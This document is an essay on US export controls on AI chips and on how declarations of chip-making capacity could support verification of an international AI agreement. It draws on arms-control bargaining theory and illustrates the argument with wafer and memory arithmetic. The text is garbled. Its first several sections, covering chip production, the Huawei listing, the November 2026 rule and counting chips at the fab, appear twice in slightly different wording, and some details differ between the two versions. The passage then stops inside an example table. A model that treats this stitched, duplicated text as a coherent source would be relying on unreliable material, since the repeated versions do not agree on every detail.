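# Export controls and mutual disclosure of chip-making capacity

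## Why the same facts serve both export controls and verification

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, and developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of these AI chips at once. A government that can influence the supply of AI chips can therefore influence who builds such systems and how fast. One way to do this is through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain places, firms or uses. Since 2019 the United States, with partial support from Japan and the Netherlands, has assembled such rules into a denial regime, a set of controls meant to keep China from buying the most capable AI chips and from making its own. An international agreement to limit advanced AI would need a verification regime, a set of declarations, inspections and other checks that let each party judge whether the others comply. No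 such agreement exists, but if states negotiate one, an early item is likely to be the capacity declaration, in which a state formally lists its chip-making plants and what they can produce.

Export controls and verification both require knowing how much each stage of chip production can turn out. An inspector needs this to work out how many AI chips China could have made last year, and an official in Washington needs it to decide which tool or material to withhold next.

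### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first design the chip, using electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. They send the finished files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most AI chip designers own no fabs, so they order from a foundry, a fab that manufactures other firms' designs.

Machines in the fab build up the circuit layer by layer on wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. They deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film along the pattern, and repeat. The whole process takes many hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Older deep ultraviolet machines can reach similar dimensions if the fab exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer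 and causes more defects. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing in a period. Only about sixty large AI processors fit on a wafer. Some of them fail, and the share that work is called the yield.

The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and memory makers produce it in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins processor dies and memory stacks into one AI chip, usually on a thin base of silicon wiring that carries data between them. Engineers test the processor dies before this step to avoid wasting memory on defective ones, then test the finished chip.

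Few firms lead at any stage, and nearly all of them are based in the United States or in places that cooperate with it.

| Stage | Leading firms outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Empyrean |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | SMEE |
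| Other fab tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET |

An input with few suppliers, whose denial limits the output of the whole production chain, is a chokepoint. A little arithmetic shows why an inspector would find the chokepoints without looking for them. For a single chip design, and leaving stockpiles aside, monthly output *N* cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities:

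$$N \le \min\left(W \times D \times Y,\ \frac{H}{s},\ P\right)$$

Here *W* is wafer starts, *D* the number of processor dies that fit on a wafer, *Y* the yield, *H* the supply of HBM stacks, *s* the number of stacks in each chip, and *P* the number of chips that the packaging lines can assemble. In an invented example, a country starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 dies, and half the dies work, which gives 300,000 processors. Its packaging lines can handle 200,000. Each chip needs six memory stacks, and the country can obtain 900,000 stacks, enough for 150,000 chips. Output is therefore capped at 150,000 chips, which is the number an inspector needs. An export-control official can use the same three figures to see that blocking a few more lithography machines would change nothing this year, while every six memory stacks withheld would remove one AI chip.

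### From the Huawei listing to the H200

The US began with a single company, Huawei. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, put Huawei on its Entity List. Exports to the foreign organisations on this list need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Huawei could still order chips from foreign foundries, so in 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, BIS widened its foreign direct product rule. Any firm, anywhere, that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei now came under US controls. Practically every advanced fab uses some American equipment, so the rule gave the US leverage over production in Taiwan and South Korea as well.

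The October 2022 rules shifted export controls from named firms to China as a whole. They covered certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said they aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips with the link between processors slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. In December 2024 BIS added country-wide controls on HBM and advanced packaging equipment, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. By then the controls affected every stage in the table above. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts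 regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

In 2025 the US both tightened and loosened its controls, which had become something to trade. BIS required a licence for the H20, then in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. It also imposed licence requirements on design software and withdrew them in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. US rules still kept Nvidia's much stronger H200 out of China in early December 2025, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Licences for the H200 followed, making it the most capable Nvidia chip that China could lawfully buy. Under the present policy, set out in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS reviews applications for certain lower-performance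 chips case by case and presumes denial for everything else.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could not import the best American chips, but it could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. BIS did not draft it alone: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

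A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates a little under 16,000 on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards, reach the limit. A data centre that later starts to serve Chinese firms above the threshold also needs authorisation for hardware it already has. Operators who were serving such firms before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

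The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Shipments to American-owned users there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on who received what.

The terms for fabs and packaging firms matter most for production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out checks for foundries and packagers to make on advanced chips. Under this rule, a fab presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, another country of concern or one of the five added countries.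 It also requires a licence, whatever the destination, before a fab or packager may hand over such a chip to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects friendly states too, since designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and need individual approval. HBM sold separately falls outside the new data-centre control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though the earlier HBM controls remain.

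China's commerce ministry objected within a day. It accused Washington of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state outlet Global Times. The threat is credible because China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in late November.

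More controls may follow soon. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* (Eastland) describes the bills as targeting chip sales, sales of chip-making equipment by firms such as ASML, and smuggling. None was yet law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would as introduced give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling the licensed H200s. Within about a year, the United States allowed sales of a stronger class of chip and then began to restrict them again, so anyone drafting disclosure terms has to assume that export controls will keep changing.

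### Why an agreement would count chips at the fab

An agreement that limited AI by limiting computing power would have to count chips somewhere. The natural place is the data centre where they run, but the American experience suggests that counting them there would be hard. BIS has legal authority over the sellers and can fine them heavily, yet it still loses track of the chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a law requiring every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it is in, which suggests that this isn't already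 known. An inspector from a foreign state or an international body would start with far less authority over the sellers than BIS has.

Fabs are much harder to hide. An advanced one costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, draws as much power as a town and depends on machines from a handful of suppliers. Only a few dozen fabs in the world matter for AI. If inspectors can establish how many AI chips leave each one, and give each chip an identity as it leaves, then every new chip is recorded from the start and a state has to explain any that later go missing. This argument for declaring production seems to me strong in outline, but it is narrower than it first looks.

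## Why the same facts serve both export controls and verification

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, and developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of these AI chips at once. A government that can influence the supply of the chips can influence who builds such systems, and how fast. One way to do this is through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain places, firms or uses. Since 2019 the United States, with partial support from Japan and the Netherlands, has built a denial regime, a set of export controls meant to keep China from buying the most capable AI chips and from making its own. An international agreement to limit advanced AI would need a verification regime, the declarations, inspections and other checks that each party uses to judge whether the others comply. No such agreement exists.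 If states negotiate one, an early item is likely to be the capacity declaration, a state's formal statement of its chip-making plants and what they can produce.

Export controls and verification both depend on knowing how much each stage of chip production can turn out. An inspector needs this to estimate how many AI chips China could have made last year, and an official in Washington needs it to decide which tool or material to withhold next.

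### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first lay out tens of billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, then send the finished files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most designers of AI chips don't own fabs, so they order from a foundry, a fab that manufactures other firms' designs.

Machines in the fab build the circuit layer by layer on wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. They deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film along the pattern, and repeat. The whole process takes many hundreds of steps and roughly three months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Older deep ultraviolet machines can reach similar dimensions if the fab exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more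 defects. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing in a period. Only about sixty large AI processors fit on a wafer. Some of those fail, and the share that work is called the yield.

The processor also needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which memory makers produce in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins processor dies and HBM stacks into one AI chip, usually on a thin base of silicon wiring that carries data between them. Engineers test the processor dies before packaging, to avoid wasting memory on a defective one, and test the finished chip afterwards.

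Only a few firms lead each stage of chip-making, and nearly all are headquartered in the United States or in places that cooperate with it.

| Stage | Leading firms outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Empyrean |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | SMEE |
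| Other fab tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET |

An input with few suppliers, whose denial limits the output of the whole production chain, is a chokepoint. A little arithmetic shows why an inspector would find the chokepoints without looking for them. For a single chip design, and leaving stockpiles aside, monthly output *N* cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities:

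$$N \le \min\left(W \times D \times Y,\ \frac{H}{s},\ P\right)$$

Here *W* is wafer starts, *D* the number of processor dies that fit on a wafer, *Y* the yield, *H* the supply of HBM stacks, *s* the number of stacks in each chip, and *P* the number of chips that the packaging lines can assemble. In an invented example, a country starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 dies, of which half work, so it makes 300,000 processors. Its packaging lines can handle 200,000. Each chip needs six memory stacks, and the country can obtain 900,000 stacks, enough for 150,000 chips. The ceiling is therefore 150,000 chips, which is the number an inspector wants. From the same figures, an export-control official can see that blocking a few more lithography machines would not reduce output this year, while every six memory stacks withheld would remove one AI chip.

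### From the Huawei listing to the H200

Washington began with a single company, Huawei. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS often refuses these licences. Huawei could still order chips from foreign foundries, so in 2020 BIS widened its foreign direct product rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rule now covered any firm, in any country, that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Practically every advanced fab uses some American equipment, so this gave Washington some control over production in Taiwan and South Korea as well.

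The October 2022 rules extended controls from named firms to China as a whole. They covered certain advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy and to manufacture advanced computing chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips with the link between processors slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia released another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added country-wide controls on HBM and advanced packaging equipment, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List. By then the controls affected every stage in the table above. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard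 HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

In 2025 the US tightened some export controls and then relaxed them in exchange for money or concessions. BIS first required a licence for the H20, then approved its sale in August for 15 per cent of the proceeds. It also imposed licence requirements on design software and withdrew them in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In early December 2025, US rules still kept Nvidia's much stronger H200 out of China, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). The US later licensed sales of the H200, making it the most capable Nvidia chip that China could lawfully buy. BIS now reviews applications for certain lower-performance chips case by case and presumes denial for other sales to China, according to A&O Shearman's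 *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had other ways to use them. One was to buy through a subsidiary abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary sits, though officials disagreed over whether the gap had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Another was to rent the chips in somebody else's data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule against that practice, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

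A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates a little under 16,000 on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards, reach the limit. A data centre that starts to serve Chinese firms above the threshold also needs authorisation for hardware it already has. Operators who were serving such firms before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

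The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Shipments to American-owned users there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on who received what.

The terms for fabs and packaging firms matter most for production. They tighten the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which a fab must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of the five added countries or various others on BIS's lists. It also requires a licence, whatever the destination,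 before a fab or packager may transfer such a chip for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This requirement also affects designers in friendly states. Those headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new data-centre control does not cover HBM as a separate item, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

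China's commerce ministry objected within a day. It accused Washington of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), from the state outlet Global Times. China has the means to retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in late November.

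More controls may follow soon. According to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, congressional leaders in early December cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills would restrict sales of chips, restrict sales of chip-making equipment and, in Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary, tag every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to. None was yet law. Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling the licensed H200s. Within about a year, the United States began to allow sales of a stronger class of chip and then moved to restrict them again, so anyone who drafts disclosure terms has to assume that the controls will keep changing.

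### Why an agreement would count chips at the fab

An agreement that limited AI by limiting computing power would require counting chips, most naturally in the data centres where they run. The American experience suggests that this would be hard. BIS has legal authority over the sellers but still loses track of the chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Congress is considering tags for chips, which suggests that their locations are not reliably known. An inspector from a foreign state or an international body would start with far less authority than BIS has.

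Fabs are hard to hide. An advanced one costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, draws as much power as a town and depends on machines from a handful of suppliers. If inspectors can establish how many AI chips leave each fab and record an identity for each one, a state has to explain any that later go missing. This is a strong argument for declaring production, but its scope is limited.

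The fab count limits the growth of a hidden stock of chips, but it does not address chips that a state hid before the count began. If a country has hidden a tenth of its computing power and the total doubles every year, the hidden share falls to about 1 per cent after three years. Under an agreement that capped production, the total would no longer grow that fast, and the hidden share would stay near a tenth until the chips wore out. Verifiers would therefore want data on past production as well as present capacity, since they could use old wafer starts and yields to estimate how many chips should exist.

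Deciding what the declaration should cover is also difficult. Advanced packaging may let firms combine several chips from older production lines to match the performance of a newer one, so a declaration limited to the most advanced fabs could miss real capacity. China's holdings also depend on foreign suppliers. It has access to foreign-owned foundries, on its own soil and in Taiwan, and it imports chips, both legally and illegally. A Chinese declaration would therefore set an upper limit on China's stock only if combined with matching figures from the firms that supply it from abroad, most of which are American, Taiwanese or South Korean.

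### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not about disclosing chip-making capacity. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

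It remains unconfirmed whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to NDTV, the Chinese account of the meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but a market-news site is not strong enough support for its claim of an agreement. In neither account was the meeting a formal session of the Dialogue.

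Neither the September announcement, as Berkowitz reports it, nor what Bessent described includes production data. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the summit expected incident notices at most. One of them, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo, thought even the incident channel would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information passing through it. Figures for yield and memory supply are much more sensitive than a notice about a runaway program.

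The trade truce offers little protection against new chip controls either. It runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Under the original deal of late 2025, Washington suspended for a year an export-control rule that extended the Entity List to firms at least half-owned by listed ones. But BIS issued the November rule while the truce was in force.

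A drafter would thus start from scratch and have to settle two questions. The first is whether export controls and verification can coexist when the government that receives China's production figures also decides what China may buy. The second is what the United States and its allies must disclose about their own fabs, which make most of the world's AI chips, before China has any reason to disclose in return.

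## What a capacity declaration would reveal to a state that runs export controls

The fear that a Chinese capacity declaration would help Washington aim its export controls reflects a general problem in arms control. Two rivals could often both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the need for verification. Each state must be open enough for the other to see that it complies, but the same openness may reveal its weaknesses. When this "transparency-security trade-off" is severe, no level of openness can prove compliance without endangering the state that discloses.

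### How the trade-off rules out a deal

Coe and Vaynman build a bargaining model with two states, one that monitors and a second that might arm. Applied to chips, the monitoring state is the United States, and arming would mean that China makes more AI chips than an agreement allows. In each period, the second state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the investment does not succeed at once, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the second state is open.

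The agreement holds only if *τ* is high enough to make cheating a poor bet. This minimum rises if a state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. But openness also improves what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict, written here as *W*(*τ*), and so gives it a reason to abandon the agreement. Both states stay in only if

$$1 + \delta W(\tau) - k + \delta\left[\lambda G + (1-\lambda)V\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

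The right side is everything the two states have to share, at one unit per period, with later periods discounted by *δ*. The left side is the total they could get by leaving the deal. The 1 is the current period's unit, which they have already divided. The monitoring state can expect *δW*(*τ*) if it turns on its partner in the next period. The other state can shut out the monitors and spend *k* to arm, which leaves it with *G* if it succeeds and *V* if it does not. If the states could get more in total by leaving than they have to share, no bargain can keep both in the deal. Since *W* grows with *τ*, the inequality sets an upper limit on openness, and a deal that relies on openness requires this limit to be at least as high as the minimum openness needed.

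In the model, if openness gave the monitoring state no advantage in a conflict, *W* would stay constant and some deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, states refuse the monitoring that would deter cheating because of what else the monitors would see. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s because their visits endangered his personal security while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

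In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, caused by a change of leader or social unrest, sometimes leads adversaries to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. This suggests that the trade-off is a strong obstacle to such verification but does not always prevent it.

### Whether industrial dependence counts as a vulnerability

Most of the secrets in Coe and Vaynman's cases are military, such as the layout of a base or the technical details of a missile. China's reliance on foreign memory or Dutch machines is a different kind of weakness, but the model can accommodate it, since the monitoring state's hostile response can be sanctions as well as an invasion or an arms build-up. One of the historical cases is similar. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might disclose stocks of war material, some of which had fallen dangerously low.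 Britain could tolerate the shortage only as long as other countries did not know about it. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about a thin stock of HBM.

Exposure would be worse in the chip case than in the model. In the model, the monitoring state can exploit what it has learned only by ending the deal and giving up its benefits. The United States would not face that choice, because BIS can amend the controls at any time by ordinary rule-making, as it did with the November 2026 rule. Unless the agreement prohibited it, the United States could keep receiving declarations and use each one to revise its licence rules. The exposure would then harm China without any breach by the United States.

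Denial costs the supplier revenue. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign technology companies, including the leading makers of chip tools. A ban on everything would forfeit much of that income, while a precise ban would have the same effect on AI chips and forfeit much less. Good data on Chinese production would therefore make denial cheaper as well as more effective.

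Figures showing that China depends on a foreign input lose their value to BIS once Chinese firms make an adequate substitute. The most damaging facts are therefore ones Washington doesn't already know about inputs China can't replace for several years.

### How hard AI chips are to tell apart from ordinary ones

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to identify which technologies make the trade-off most severe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A warship looks different from a freighter, so a navy can count warships from a distance, but a fermenter that makes vaccines could also make a biological weapon. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

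If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology is highly integrated, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which inspectors need close access that no state will grant. They sorted 24 weapons technologies and found five that fit for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The only agreement to emerge in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They predict that AI will fall in the dead zone too.

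Applying that prediction directly to fabs would be a mistake. Vaynman and Volpe excluded means of production, and components such as microprocessors, because neither is a weapon in itself. They think most of what they excluded would have scored as indistinguishable and highly integrated. No agreement limits these technologies, but they don't count that as support for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them mutually. States would make an agreement on AI only if they had decided that mutual restraint was worthwhile.

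A fab is easy to find, but its output is hard to classify from outside. The same production line can process wafers for phones and AI chips, and the fab can shift its allocation between them. A verifier would therefore want figures for the whole line, which would also reveal the fab's phone-chip production. Finished packages are much easier to identify, because few products other than AI and high-performance computing chips combine a large processor with several HBM stacks. Inspectors might sensibly prefer to count chips at the packaging stage, but this would disadvantage China because its dependence on foreign HBM would be most visible there.

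In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a national project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. Verification has historically worked under those conditions. They may be right about the project, but the fabs that supplied it would still make chips for everybody else, so a capacity declaration would also cover civilian industry.

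Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both theories to the computing power that developers use to train AI. He places it between missile silos, which are easy to see, and biotechnology, and warns that monitors could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs, so applying the warning to fabs is an inference, but fab data would show the bottlenecks more directly. Daley also points out that a rival can store compliance data and combine it later with satellite images, hiring records and supply-chain movements, so a figure that looks harmless when declared may not stay harmless.

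He describes a loop that negotiators should expect. A state that fears such inferences restricts its data, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital then demand closer access, which makes the first state more fearful.

### The items in a declaration

How much a declaration would hurt the declaring state depends on what it adds to what the state running the controls already knows. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP is useful for judging this because the Committee wants tighter controls and treats whatever American officials cannot see as a gap to close. The table draws partly on the report's findings. The pairing of items with controls and the ratings in the last column are inferences from the rules now in force.

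| Declared item | Control it would help aim | What outsiders already know | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and owner | Entity List entries for fabs and their affiliates | Large fabs are public; ownership of small firms is often unclear | Low |
| Process generation | Tool bans on fabs that make advanced chips | Press reports and dismantled chips give a late picture | Medium |
| Wafer starts | Limits on tools and materials | Some companies publish total capacity, but not the AI share | Medium |
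| Yield | Measurement tools, process software, engineering help | Rough outside estimates | High |
| Tool makes and numbers | Country-wide bans on tools China cannot replace | Foreign makers know their own sales; present location and Chinese-made tools are less clear | Medium |
| Spare parts and servicing | Bans on parts, software updates and repair visits | Toolmakers know their own service work; third-party repairs are hard to see | High |
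| HBM output, imports and stocks | Memory controls, and tool bans on Chinese memory makers | Domestic output is very small; stocks are uncertain | High |
| Packaging capacity | Packaging tools, and licences for packagers | The main firms are public; AI volumes are not | Medium |
| Suppliers | Entity List entries, and controls on what suppliers import | Company filings name some and mask others | High |
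| Customers | Foundry checks on chip designers, and Entity List entries | Filings give part of the picture; front companies obscure the rest | High |

Process generation matters because BIS and its allies restrict many tools only for fabs they have identified as advanced. The Committee describes a 7-nanometre line that Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker, was reportedly preparing. (The number labels a process generation, and smaller means more advanced.) When the Committee wrote, Huali's fab was not on the Entity List, and nobody had publicly identified its suppliers. The Committee fears that such a fab may already have all the tools it needs by the time Washington and its allies agree that it is advanced. A truthful declaration would remove this delay, which would be a large gain for BIS even though newspapers had already reported the line's existence.

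Knowing a fab's yield would help BIS work out what limits its output. Suppose two fabs each make 10,000 working dies a month. One starts few wafers and loses few dies to defects, so it needs more production machines to expand. The other starts many wafers and loses most of the dies to defects, so it would benefit more from better inspection tools or outside engineers. An official would deny production machines to the first fab, and inspection tools or outside engineers to the second.

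Tool counts would add relatively little, because American, Dutch and Japanese makers know what they have sold and their governments can ask them. Tracking the tools after the sale is harder. In a letter quoted by the Committee, members of the House complained that verification visits need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. Meanwhile, China's share of ASML's deep ultraviolet machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

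China already has so many machines that keeping them running may now matter more than buying new ones. The Committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had used second-hand components and third-party engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. A declaration that listed each spare part and service contractor would show which ones the fabs depend on most. The MATCH Act, a bill the Committee supports, would prohibit servicing any tool subject to US export rules in an advanced Chinese fab. Declared service records would give officials something close to an enforcement list for such a law.

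Declaring the names of suppliers and customers carries a further risk because some of the trade is illegal under American rules. The Committee recounts how TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which passed them to Huawei. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a lawful order can proceed also depends on who the customer is. If China declared where its dies, memory and tools had come from, it might give American prosecutors evidence against the sellers, and it would lose those sources of supply. China would therefore be tempted to omit such goods, and the declaration would then lack the information a verifier most needs.

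Even a declaration of total output alone would be useful in export policy. The Committee backs another bill, the SCALE Act, that would tie limits on American AI chip exports to China's own production capacity. The bill aims to stop Beijing from importing advanced American chips when it has no domestic alternative at scale. Under such a law, a low declared output would be a reason to refuse licences, so China would have an incentive to overstate its output, whereas an agreement that capped production would give it an incentive to understate. A verifier would have to consider which incentive was stronger in any given year.

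### An example with wafers and memory

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real country. A state starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month and gives 5,000 of them to AI chips. Each wafer holds 80 processor dies, of which 35 per cent work, and each finished chip needs two. In a year the wafers yield

$$5{,}000 \times 12 \times 80 \times 0.35 = 1{,}680{,}000 \text{ working dies},$$

enough for 840,000 chips. The state can also obtain two million HBM stacks a year, and each chip takes eight, so the memory supports only 250,000 chips. Assume that packaging is not a limit.

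| Change | Chips the wafers support | Chips the memory supports | Annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| AI wafers halved | 420,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| HBM halved | 840,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
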